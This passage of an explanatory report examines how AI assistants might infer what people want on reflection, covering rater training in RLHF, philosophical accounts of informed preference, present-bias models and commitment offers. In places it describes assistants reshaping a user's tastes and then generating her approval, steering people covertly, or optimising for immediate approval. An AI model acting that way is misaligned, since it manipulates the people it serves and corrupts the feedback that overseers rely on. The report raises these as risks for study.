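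RLHF usually assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, which the researchers call partial return. They may instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one with better decisions. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. In one clip, it drives three moves straight towards the goal and scores −3. In another, it drives three moves away and picks up a coin, scoring −2. The second clip's partial return is higher by 1 point. But it leaves the vehicle nine moves from the goal, able to finish with at most 39 points rather than 44, so the first clip has less regret by 5 points. If a rater judges by regret and the training procedure assumes partial return, it will infer that she cares more about coins than she does.

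The researchers tested three ways of bringing people's answers closer to one of these models:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. This worked for both models, but a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function.
- They taught people to work out one of the two quantities and to judge by it. This also worked for both models when people judged clips from the task they had trained on.
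- They changed the wording of the question. This helped significantly only for some models in some settings.

Training is the most practical of these methods that had a strong effect, but the effect didn't always transfer to a new task. After training on the vehicle task, people judged clips of a spaceship with different rewards. Those who had learned partial return still followed it more closely than an untrained group, but those who had learned regret didn't follow regret any more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a harder rule and then a new task tired people, and the regret group did report more trouble concentrating.

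Any mathematical model of human judgement will leave something out, and training people can narrow the gap without anyone having to identify what is missing. It could also let developers choose a model that is easy to compute or needs less data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they don't try to change what people want, only how people turn those wants into answers. This is similar to teaching someone to use a rating scale.

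However, a better fit between the answers and the model doesn't guarantee a better reward function. In the original task, answers from people trained to judge by regret led to near-optimal driving more often than answers from an untrained group. People trained on partial return also matched their model more closely, but the rewards inferred from their answers performed comparatively poorly. A developer who checked only the fit would have judged both kinds of training successful.

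Training raters could hide a mismatch between the model and what they care about. If raters learn to add up the good and bad points of each clip, their answers will fit a model that adds up points, even if they care about something the sum leaves out. The developer then won't see the poor fit that might have revealed the problem. The risk is greatest for partial return because, according to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, earlier research found that regret describes people's untrained preferences better.

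The experiments couldn't measure this risk directly. Participants learned the point values in advance and judged clips by those values, not by their own goals. In real use, people would have to express their own wishes through a rule that someone else had chosen. The normative assumption is that the rule captures everything that matters in those wishes. One possible check is to show the resulting behaviour to people who haven't had the training and ask whether it is what they wanted.

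## What does it mean to want something on reflection?

We need a standard to call a choice a mistake, and the usual one is reflective preference. By this standard, a choice is a mistake if the person wouldn't want it given enough information, time and thought. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about what counts as enough, and some doubt that people have a single set of reflective preferences.

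### Advice from a better-informed self

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise he is dehydrated. Milk would make him worse, but he would soon get better if he drank clear fluids.

Railton imagines a second version of Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who reasons perfectly and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances. Something is good for Lonnie if Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want it if he were in Lonnie's place. By this test, Lonnie should drink the fluids. The test concerns what the informed self would want for the uninformed one because the two have different needs. An essay by crazy88 and a co-author on the forum LessWrong gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She has good reason to look up the times, but her informed self already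 knows them.

In Railton's account, the facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make the fluids good for him, not Lonnie-Plus's opinion. Lonnie-Plus is a way to identify those facts. An assistant that already knew them could therefore use them as a doctor would, without simulating an ideal Lonnie.

Richard Brandt instead tests the desire itself. In his version, which Murphy (1999) quotes in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a desire is irrational if the person would lose it after thinking about the facts clearly and repeatedly. The two tests can give different results, since Lonnie might still crave milk however often he thought about dehydration.

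Another question is why anyone should obey a better-informed version of themselves. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's account either lacks authority over the person or is circular. Knowledge alone doesn't obviously give the informed self's wishes any authority, but if we add that she wants what is good for the person, the account uses the idea it is meant to define.

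### Can one adviser compare every life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. As crazy88's essay explains, Sobel starts from the claims that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. A fully informed adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. She would then look back on each life from a perspective she never had while living it, and the process might have driven her mad.

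Sobel also objects that the adviser's views will change over time, so it's unclear which moment's advice should count. Sobel's other objection is that an adviser used to perfect knowledge might think her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as some people might think they'd be better off dead than living with a severe brain injury.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, objects that the adviser may be a stranger to the person being advised. Kurt Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. If she has no empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

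Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness also means choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have no settled character on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments count against requiring full information but not against more modest standards, such as knowing everything the person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available. The thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers the worry about strangers by counting people's ideals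 among their motives. The tactless friend may wish she were kinder, in which case she already wants her adviser's empathy.

Crazy88's essay considers replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of the person, developed from different starting times along different paths, and they would vote and bargain. This could combine conflicting advice without requiring anyone to live several lives and forget them. However, the members might still look down on the ordinary person, and none of them would have lived every life. If most paths led to madness, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad. Detailed simulations might also have moral claims of their own.

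According to the essay, a definition of what is good for someone has to work in every case, while an assistant needs only a reasonably accurate guide. Sobel's and Rosati's objections matter most for choices that change who a person becomes, such as whether to have children. They hardly affect Lonnie's case, because he can decide what to drink without comparing whole lives.

### Extrapolating what humanity wants

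Yudkowsky adapted the idea for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A and his volition is to take box B.

In a comment under crazy88's essay, Yudkowsky describes how an AI might work out what a person would want on reflection. The AI would build a model that predicts her decisions, separate what she ultimately values from what she believes, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. If she reaches for a glass of bleach that she thinks is water, the corrected model will predict that she chooses water instead. Separating values from beliefs is the difficult step, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine how to do it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an accurate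 model of human decisions would be very messy, and that extracting coherent goals from it would take more than correcting beliefs.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also corrects for more than false beliefs. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and sincerely says he is protecting others. His real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

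Each correction moves further from the actual person, and Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust the result:

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person now. At a short distance, she would readily agree. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.
- **Spread** is how unpredictable the wish is.
- **Muddle** is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only until she gets one.

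As distance or spread increases, recommendations to do something should weaken much faster than warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

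Yudkowsky intended CEV for humanity as a whole, and the AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. It would consider how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, recommends it only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

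Many of the objections to ideal advisers also apply to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because it has to extrapolate each person's wishes before it can combine them. CEV also depends on whether a person would end up with the same wishes however they became fully informed. Railton hoped we could work out an informed person's desires by changing one belief at a time, but he called it a "big 'if'" whether the order of the changes would matter.

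### Counting only what people choose

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that doesn't rely on imaginary advisers. Under this rule, option A is better for someone than option B only if, in all the choices that count, she never picks B when A is also available.

Under the rule, neither option is better for the person who plans to wait for $110 on day 31 but takes $100 when day 30 arrives. Adding more situations can't produce a ranking, because one contrary choice is enough to remove it. By contrast, an assistant that treats inconsistent choices as noise usually becomes more confident as it sees more of them.

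To get more rankings, economists have to discard some choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when there is evidence that someone misunderstood her options. In their example, American visitors to Britain look the wrong way and step in front of cars, which doesn't show that they want to be hit. But the person with the $100 understood her options both times. Economists would conclude that waiting is better for her if they discarded her choice on day 30, and that taking the money is better if they discarded her plan. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Full-Stack Alignment* that choices alone can't show which conditions to disregard.

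The gaps are also a strength, because an assistant that followed the rule would at least recognise when a person's choices gave it no reason to prefer one option to another.

### Is there a rational person inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize a broader habit in economics of "purifying" people's preferences by working out what they would choose without their biases. They argue that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants, and they see no good reason to believe that such an agent exists.

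Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake comes first on the counter and fruit when the fruit does. She knows what both are and has made no logical error. Perfect memory, intelligence and self-control would not give her a reason to prefer one to the other, so there may be no fact about which she really wants.

The planner–reward model described earlier has the same structure, with a consistent reward function inside a flawed planner, so the criticism applies to much of the research on inferring goals. It is weaker when someone has a clear goal and a false belief, as with Lonnie or the person who reaches for the bleach. We don't need a complete inner ranking of her preferences to see that she doesn't want to be poisoned.

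### Doing without true preferences

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five essays, Charlie Steiner applies a similar doubt to AI. Steiner writes that people are physical systems with no list of values written inside them. The values an observer attributes to someone depend on the observer's decisions about which physical system to study, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the person's preferences to new situations.

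Steiner calls the usual form of Goodhart's law "absolute" because it compares an inferred goal with a person's true values. If even a small gap between them can lead to disaster, an assistant has to infer those values almost exactly, which is nearly impossible. "Relative" Goodhart compares several reasonable models of the person with one another. In this version, optimisation goes wrong when it does well according to one model and badly according to the others.

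This requires a way to tell which inferred preferences deserve attention. Steiner calls a preference "competent" if describing someone as having it helps to predict her behaviour reliably across many situations. For example, she competently prefers two bananas to one if this preference explains what she does in shops, at home and when friends offer her fruit. A preference is less competent if what she says she wants depends on which arguments she read first. One possible score for competence is the amount of information that a model of her with the preference provides about her behaviour, minus the amount needed to describe the model.

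Competent preferences are enough to identify obvious failures. Trainers once gave dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish brought out of the pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into pieces. We can call this a failure without knowing everything the trainers valued, because any sensible model of them includes wanting a clean pool.

But a preference can predict someone's behaviour well without being important to her, and competent preferences can conflict. Steiner therefore adds meta-preferences, which here include preferences about how others should interpret us. An assistant can then fail in three ways:

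- It can model people in a way they would reject, for example by assuming that whatever they did is what they wanted.
- It can settle a conflict between their preferences in a way they dislike. Someone who likes both dancing and sugar doesn't want to give up dancing to stay at home eating sugar.
- It can bring about situations so strange that models of their preferences no longer agree.

To illustrate the third failure, suppose an assistant has ten models of someone's taste in food. All ten give a familiar meal 8 out of 10. Nine give an unusual meal 2, and the tenth gives it 1,000. The unusual meal's average is 101.8, so an assistant that averages the models will order it. Averaging would be right if one model were true and the assistant didn't know which. Steiner thinks no single model is the true one, and proposes giving more weight to the pessimistic models, which would favour the familiar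 meal.

This mostly moves the problem to meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about how they are modelled. Steiner acknowledges that an assistant must infer these too from what people say and do, that they can conflict, and that the result depends on the assistant's starting assumptions. He accepts this circularity. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to meta-preferences.

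The new problem may be easier in some cases, since hardly anyone wants an assistant to treat all their mistakes as goals, but it is no easier where people's views about themselves are unsettled. Steiner's argument shows that inferring values requires contestable decisions, but it doesn't prove that people have no true values. His caution about strange situations makes sense whether or not they do.

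### Values behind the rankings

Edelman and colleagues object to using rankings of preferences at all. A ranking can show that someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, but not whether ambition or social pressure leads her to do so. It also leaves out why she wants things, for example that she wants to be healthy so she can be there for her children. Written principles can include reasons, but Edelman and colleagues argue that a plain-text principle such as "be helpful" doesn't settle what to do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

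One proposal is to use "thick" models of value, which restrict what can count as a value without dictating which values people should have. One method is to interview people about what they would pay attention to when making a difficult choice. In a test case, a Christian girl asks ChatGPT for advice about an abortion. People who disagree about abortion might still agree that the reply should be compassionate. Such a criterion counts as a value if people use it in choosing and don't care about it merely as a means to something else.

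Thick models also offer a way to tell whether a change of values is an improvement. A new value might correct an error in an old one, or explain when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, respect for the other person might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical. Someone also has to decide what counts as a value, and people who disagree about that will end up with different models.

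### Preferences that form during the conversation

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, credit Edelman and colleagues with describing layers of value but object that this work provides no mechanism for training or controlling an AI system. They also put more emphasis on how people's preferences and values change, citing evidence that people like a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate, and that making a difficult choice can change what people value. An assistant that asks what someone wants may therefore help create the answer.

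One proposal is that an assistant should improve people's well-being within five limits. It should avoid setting people's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values against one another. People should endorse the result afterwards. The assistant shouldn't change their preferences too much or too fast, and it shouldn't increase the factual errors behind those preferences. When it is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

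The second limit is a version of reflective preference that looks back from the end of the period, and it can't work alone. The news reader described earlier, whose tastes an assistant had changed, would endorse the change. The limit on influence is meant to catch such cases:

total influence = sum over time of the distance between (her expected preferences with the assistant) and (her expected preferences under a baseline)

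If the baseline is life without the assistant, the reader's new taste counts as a large influence. But curing an addiction could also count as a large influence, because the addiction would have continued without the assistant. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for addiction. They leave open the choice of baseline, the measure of distance and the size of every limit, so their framework shows where normative assumptions enter but doesn't supply them.

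### A smoker who wishes to quit

Take the woman from the start of this report, who accepts nine out of every ten cigarettes and sincerely wishes to quit. The standards have these implications for her:

| Standard | What is better for her | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Railton's informed adviser | Probably quitting | How painful quitting would be and how likely she is to succeed |
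| Brandt's test | Unclear if both desires survive the facts | Whether the craving weakens as she considers the evidence |
| Yudkowsky's volition | Quitting, at a short distance | Whether she would still agree after thinking it through |
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | Neither | Whether choices made during a craving count |
| Steiner's meta-preferences | Quitting, if she regards the habit as an addiction | How she wants others to interpret her |
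| Edelman and colleagues' thick values | Quitting, because a craving isn't a value | What she wants to quit for |
| Kanwal and Tran's limits | Quitting, if the limit on influence allows it | The baseline |

Infante and colleagues' argument suggests instead that the craving and the wish to quit both belong to the smoker, and that neither comes from a hidden rational self. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is the most sensitive to the details of the case. Because she refuses one cigarette in ten, the rule doesn't rank smoking against abstaining. If she accepted every cigarette, smoking would be better for her under the rule, unless someone discarded the choices she made during cravings.

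Most of the standards favour quitting, largely because she already wants to quit. Bob, the long-term smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's example, may be in denial about the risks, but a fully informed Bob might still advise him to stop. Yudkowsky's extrapolation could also favour quitting, but at a greater distance, because Bob would need more persuading. Steiner's approach supports quitting less, since a liking for cigarettes predicts Bob's behaviour well and he may not want anyone to treat it as an addiction.

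Another smoker might know all the risks and judge the pleasure worth them. Railton's adviser could then tell him to carry on.

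## When does an imperfect model still help a person toward what they would want on reflection?

An assistant can help someone even if its explanation of her behaviour is wrong, and can harm her even if its explanation is nearly right. Suppose Nora could file an insurance claim. Filing would take 1 unit of effort today and bring a payment worth R units later. She knows R, but her assistant doesn't. She has present bias, so she multiplies the value of anything after today by a factor b, here 0.5. *Delta Matters*, by Akagi and Kurashima, analyses a fuller version of this model that also includes a factor for ordinary impatience.

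Let R be 1.5. To Nora, filing today feels worth −1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, so she waits. Filing tomorrow feels worth 0.5 × (−1 + 1.5) = +0.25, so she would agree today to do it tomorrow. But tomorrow the effort is immediate again, so she waits again. If we count effort and payment at full weight, never filing leaves her 0.5 worse off than filing.

Counting this way gives Nora's preferences when she plans ahead priority over those she acts on in the moment, which is a normative assumption. Bernheim and Rangel's rule, for instance, would rank neither option above the other. Nora would probably accept the assumption, since it matches how she judges every day except the current one.

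### Four assistants and one unfiled claim

An assistant that assumes Nora is rational concludes from her delay that R is below 1. It takes the claim off her list, and she loses the 0.5.

An assistant that models her present bias correctly can offer a commitment, such as an appointment tomorrow with a fee for cancelling. The fee has to be more than 0.25, because filing will feel like −0.25 on the day and she'll go through with it only if cancelling feels worse.

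Another assistant thinks Nora keeps forgetting her insurance claim. A reminder won't help, because she remembers the claim but doesn't feel like doing it. If the assistant instead books her an hour with someone at the insurer, and she would be too embarrassed to cancel, the booking works as a commitment. The assistant helps her only by luck, because one of the remedies for forgetting also works for present bias, and next time it may choose the reminder.

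The last assistant accounts for present bias but overestimates it. It assumes that b is 0.25 and that R is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4. Nora would then file today only if R were above 4, so the assistant expects her to wait in every case and learns nothing about R when she does. It still expects R to be 2, the middle of the range, and pesters her until she files. If R is really 0.8, she has spent 1 unit of effort to gain 0.8. She was right to leave the claim alone, and the assistant has left her 0.2 worse off.

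| b the assistant assumes | What it infers from her delay | Average R it expects | What it does | Nora's result if R = 1.5 | Nora's result if R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | R is below 1 | 0.5 | Drops the claim | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (correct) | R is below 2 | 1 | Could go either way | – | – |
| 0.25 | Nothing | 2 | Pushes her to file | +0.5 | −0.2 |

Even an assistant that knows b exactly needs some other kind of evidence to solve the problem. The assistant in the middle row has the right model of how Nora chooses, but the claims she would put off are worth 1 on average, which is exactly what they cost her.

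### Asking a day ahead

The assistant can get that evidence by asking Nora today whether she wants to commit to filing tomorrow. Both the effort and the payment are then in the future, so she multiplies both by b:

value of committing = b × (R − 1)

This is positive exactly when R is above 1, however strong her bias is, so the assistant doesn't need to know b. Suppose it deals with many people like Nora, whose unfiled claims are worth anything from 0 to 2. If it drops every claim, they gain nothing. If it pushes everyone to file, they also gain nothing on average, because the gains and losses cancel out. If it offers a commitment, the half with claims worth more than 1 accept and gain 0.5 each on average, which is 0.25 per person across the whole group.

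The assistant can also use the offer to distinguish present bias from doubt. Suppose Nora has no present bias but thinks the insurer pays only half of such claims. She expects a claim for 1.5 to pay 0.75 on average, so she doesn't file, just like the biased Nora. But her doubt lowers the payment she expects and not the effort, so filing looks like a bad deal on any day and she turns the commitment down.

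One day's notice is enough only if b applies equally to everything after today. Under the hyperbolic formula used earlier for Alice, tomorrow's effort is still discounted noticeably less than a payment the day after. Someone asked one day ahead would accept only if R was above 1.5, while the same person asked 30 days ahead would accept if R was above about 1.03. An assistant that doesn't know the shape of someone's discounting should therefore ask well in advance.

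### When the answer misleads

An assistant can learn little from a refusal by naive people, who expect to behave tomorrow as they plan today. If Nora is naive, she thinks she'll file tomorrow anyway, so she sees no benefit in a cancellation fee, only the risk of having to pay it in an emergency. She may refuse it even though R is 1.5.

A naive person may also accept a commitment that is too weak. If the fee is 0.2, Nora will sign up expecting to file, find on the day that paying 0.2 feels better than filing, and lose the fee without having filed. A weak commitment can therefore leave her worse off than no commitment. The assistant can find out whether she wants to file without knowing her bias, but it needs some idea of b to choose a commitment strong enough to ensure that she does.

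Circumstances can change between the promise and the appointment. If Nora's child falls ill and filing now takes 1.6 units of effort, holding her to the appointment leaves her worse off by 0.1 units. Jo and colleagues describe a person who asks for advice on being more productive without realising that she is burnt out. She might sincerely accept a strict schedule, and the assistant would then be enforcing a plan she made with a wrong idea of how hard it would be for her.

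Finally, people sometimes agree because refusing is awkward. If Nora's employer provides the assistant, or her husband can see her answers, she may accept a commitment to file a claim worth 0.8. Even an honest answer reflects only what she believes the claim is worth, so the offer corrects for impatience but not for not knowing the claim's value.

### Which errors are harmless

An error in the assistant's model does no harm unless it changes what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant can't ask, and Nora's claim is worth either 1.5 or 0.8. Pushing her gains 0.5 in one case and loses 0.2 in the other, so it pays on average if the chance of the larger claim is above

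0.2 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 29%

If the true chance is 40% and the assistant thinks it is 90%, its model is badly wrong but its action is still right. If it had underestimated the chance by only 15 points, it would have dropped a claim worth pursuing. When missing an opportunity to help is much worse than helping needlessly, it is safer to overestimate a person's bias than to underestimate it. If the larger claim were worth only 1.1, so that Nora had 0.1 to gain and still 0.2 to lose, underestimating her bias would be safer.

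A person who can refuse is harmed less by the assistant's errors in either direction. If an assistant wrongly assumes b is 0.25 and pesters Nora into filing, it leaves her 0.2 worse off, but if it only offers a commitment, she declines and loses a few seconds.

Reversibility is harder to arrange. It protects people from bad plans, but Nora's commitment won't hold if she can cancel at any moment, because she'll cancel when it's time to do the work. A notice period partly solves this. If she can cancel for free until the night before, she decides while filing is still in the future, so she'll keep the appointment if R is 1.5 and cancel if she discovers that it's 0.8. She would still need a way to cancel in a real emergency on the day, and a person with present bias will be tempted to treat minor problems as emergencies.

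### A wrong model that beat the right one

Physical therapy and online courses, like Nora's claim, take sustained effort and offer little immediate reward. Nofshin's *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* describes assistants that decide when and how to support people through such tasks. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) examines how well such an assistant has to understand the way people discount the future.

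*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) introduced the idea of an assistant whose actions briefly change how a person decides. In simulations of such an assistant, a person can work towards a large reward, such as recovery, or settle for a smaller, closer one, such as watching television. At each step the assistant can make her temporarily more far-sighted, perhaps by reminding her that therapy will let her return to a favourite sport.

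The simulated people discounted hyperbolically, so a reward t steps away counted for 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where a higher k means a more impatient person. Planning with this formula is slow and awkward for a computer. Moore and colleagues therefore looked for an exponential rate that would be wrong in a safe direction. They proposed keeping this fraction of the value at each step:

safe rate = 1 / (1 + k)

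Suppose k is 1, and recovery is worth 1 but comes two steps later than the television. Nora's counterpart values recovery at 1/3, but the assistant, using the safe rate of 0.5, thinks she values it at 0.25. If television is worth 0.4 to her, she'll choose it, and the assistant correctly predicts that she needs a nudge. If television is worth 0.3, she'll choose therapy by herself, and the assistant nudges her needlessly. The assistant never misses a needed nudge, because its assumed curve falls at least as fast as her real one. The mean hazard rate, an older rule from economics, would put the value of recovery at only about 0.14. An assistant using that rule would never miss a needed nudge either, but it would also nudge her needlessly if television were worth 0.2.

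The proof assumes that actions have predictable results, that effort carries no penalty and that the assistant treats its nudges as having the greatest possible effect. Moore and colleagues dropped most of these assumptions in their experiments, which used 1,000 small random worlds with five runs in each. The assistant also had to learn where people's actions led. It earned 1 point when the person reached the goal, lost 1 when they settled for the distraction and lost 0.1 for each nudge.

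The assistant with the safe rate did better than one that used the hyperbolic formula with the correct k. The hyperbolic assistant predicted people's valuations more accurately, but it more often wrongly assumed that a person would reach the goal unaided. When the researchers told it where every action led, it did about as well as an assistant that knew everything. So the trouble came from its poor knowledge of where actions led, not from its model of the person.

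An assistant that nudged all the time never missed a needed nudge, but its rate of needless ones was 0.8, compared with 0.075 for one using the mean hazard rate and less for one using the safe rate, and its overall score was low. Using the safe rate also beat learning each person's rate from her behaviour, especially early on and when the goal was close. The advantage shrank for distant goals. Moore and colleagues suggest starting from the safe rate and adjusting it as data come in.

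The two assistants differed in more than the shape of discounting they assumed. The one with the safe rate assumed that its nudges were as strong as possible, while the hyperbolic one was given their true strength, and an assistant that assumes nudges always work will nudge more. The scoring also favoured nudging, since it penalised a failure ten times as heavily as a needless reminder. That weighting may be fair for physical therapy, but it would be less fair for an app that interrupts someone forty times a day.

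The simulated people also valued the goal most, and the assistant knew this. In Nora's terms, it knew that R was above 1. The result therefore covers only how to help someone towards a known goal, not how to avoid helping her towards a goal she doesn't have.

Help that works by reducing someone's short-sightedness tends to do little harm when the assistant is wrong about her goals, provided it doesn't exaggerate the benefits. Suppose Nora gives future benefits only half their full weight (b = 0.5), and the effort of filing a claim is equivalent to a benefit of 1 today. If an assistant makes the future more vivid and raises b to 0.7, a claim worth 1.5 feels like 1.05, so she files it. A claim worth 0.8 feels like 0.56, and she wouldn't file it even with b at 1. A fee for not filing, or constant pestering, can get her to file either one.

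### What people accept when someone offers

Simulated people can't refuse help or resent it. Evidence from real people is thinner, and most of it concerns parts of the problem.

The economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a strong commitment with smokers in the Philippines and published the results in 2010. Smokers could pay money into an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered this accepted, but the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests after a year. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, it helped roughly one in four of them to quit.

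This supports offering commitments to people who may want to change. It also shows that a refusal reveals little, since the other 89% may have liked smoking, expected to quit without help, or correctly expected to lose the money. A nicotine test can show who stopped smoking, but not whether people were glad of the arrangement, especially those who lost their deposits.

In *Should robots comply with our instructions or intentions?* (2026), Horter and colleagues found that in some circumstances people prefer a machine to follow the intent behind an instruction over its literal wording. This is some support for assistants that interpret what people say, but weaker support for assistants that overrule what people choose. Someone who says "left" and means "right" will agree, as soon as anyone asks, that the robot should go right, but Nora, on the day, means it when she says she doesn't want to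 file.

A robot can also let people confirm its interpretation. *Distill* (2026) describes an interface that breaks an instruction into actions and has the person click on each one to show what matters most. In one example, the robot has to take medication to a doctor and then follow up with a nurse about lab results. Online participants tried one version in which researchers gave them an intention and observed whether the interface led them to it, and another in which the task was open-ended. A tool like this lets people correct misunderstandings before the robot acts on them, but it can't correct for present bias, because a person influenced by that bias would confirm the wrong thing.

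### The charge of paternalism

Some critics object that all of this is paternalistic, even when it works. They argue that an adult like Nora is entitled to leave an insurance claim unfiled, and that an assistant that arranges her life so that she files it is treating her as a child. The assistant may also be wrong about what is good for her, since it knows less about her than she does.

Research on discounting gives the first part some force, because impatience isn't always a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) cites work on circumstances in which hyperbolic discounting is the best policy. In one theory, a reward may disappear before the person gets it. The risk is constant, but she doesn't know how high it is. For any particular risk λ, the chance that the reward survives to time t is exp(−λt). As Moore and colleagues explain, if she thinks low risks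 are likelier than high ones, following an exponential distribution with mean k, the average of these chances is

1 / (1 + kt)

A person who has good reason to distrust promises of future reward can discount those rewards according to the hyperbolic formula, and so look just like someone with a bias. An assistant that "corrected" her would be replacing what she has learned from experience with its own optimistic assumption that the rewards will arrive.

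The best-known reply is the libertarian paternalism of the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argue that steering is often unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, and an employer has to decide whether new staff are enrolled in the pension scheme by default. Since some arrangement must exist, they say, it might as well be one that leaves people better off by their own judgment, as long as they can easily opt out. An assistant is in the same position whenever it puts Nora's tasks in some order.

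Critics answer that "by their own lights" assumes an answer to the question in dispute, since Nora's view of the claim depends on when we ask her. Infante and colleagues' doubts about an inner rational agent apply here. An easy exit also protects people less if they have the bias that justified steering them. Suppose an assistant signs Nora up for a service that will cost her 0.2 more than it's worth, and cancelling takes 0.15 units of effort today. She should cancel if the future saving gets full weight, but she sees it as only 0.1, so she puts off cancelling, perhaps for years. A designer who saw the low cancellation rate might conclude that customers were happy.

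The claim that steering is unavoidable is also weaker for assistants than for cafeterias. A cafeteria can't consult every customer before arranging the food, but an assistant can ask Nora whether and when she wants help with procrastination. If she says yes, and can change her mind with a day's notice, the assistant is carrying out her plan, and the objection to steering is much weaker. The objection is still strong when the assistant steers people without telling them or decides for itself which of their choices count.

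### When the assistant produces the approval

An obvious safeguard is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad of the help. But their answers are less independent than they seem.

Timing alone can distort people's judgments of whether something was worth doing. Before Nora files, the effort is immediate and the payment is distant. Afterwards the effort is over and the payment has arrived, so she may say she's glad she filed even if the claim was worth only 0.8. Hindsight may make her too generous, just as present bias made her too reluctant beforehand. It is better to ask whether she would sign up for the same arrangement next month, because the effort and the payment are then both in the future again, and she now knows from experience what they are like.

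A person's approval doesn't show that the assistant helped her if the assistant has changed what she wants or believes. The news reader whose tastes an assistant had reshaped would gladly sign up for another month. The anchoring that Jo and colleagues describe can have a similar effect, because someone who started from the assistant's first suggestion may judge the result by a standard the assistant supplied. Horter and colleagues add that confirmation bias may lead people to accept a language model's advice with little questioning. If an assistant tells Nora every evening how well her new routine is working, she will probably agree.

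Developers could reduce this effect by recording what someone hopes for before the assistant starts, and by comparing her with similar people who, by chance, didn't get the help. They should also ask people who stopped using the assistant, since they are the most likely to have disliked it and the least likely to fill in a survey. These steps would show how much of her approval existed before the assistant started, though not which set of wants is really hers.

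### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should care about people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

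OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The central passage, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises models that optimise for immediate approval and any model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

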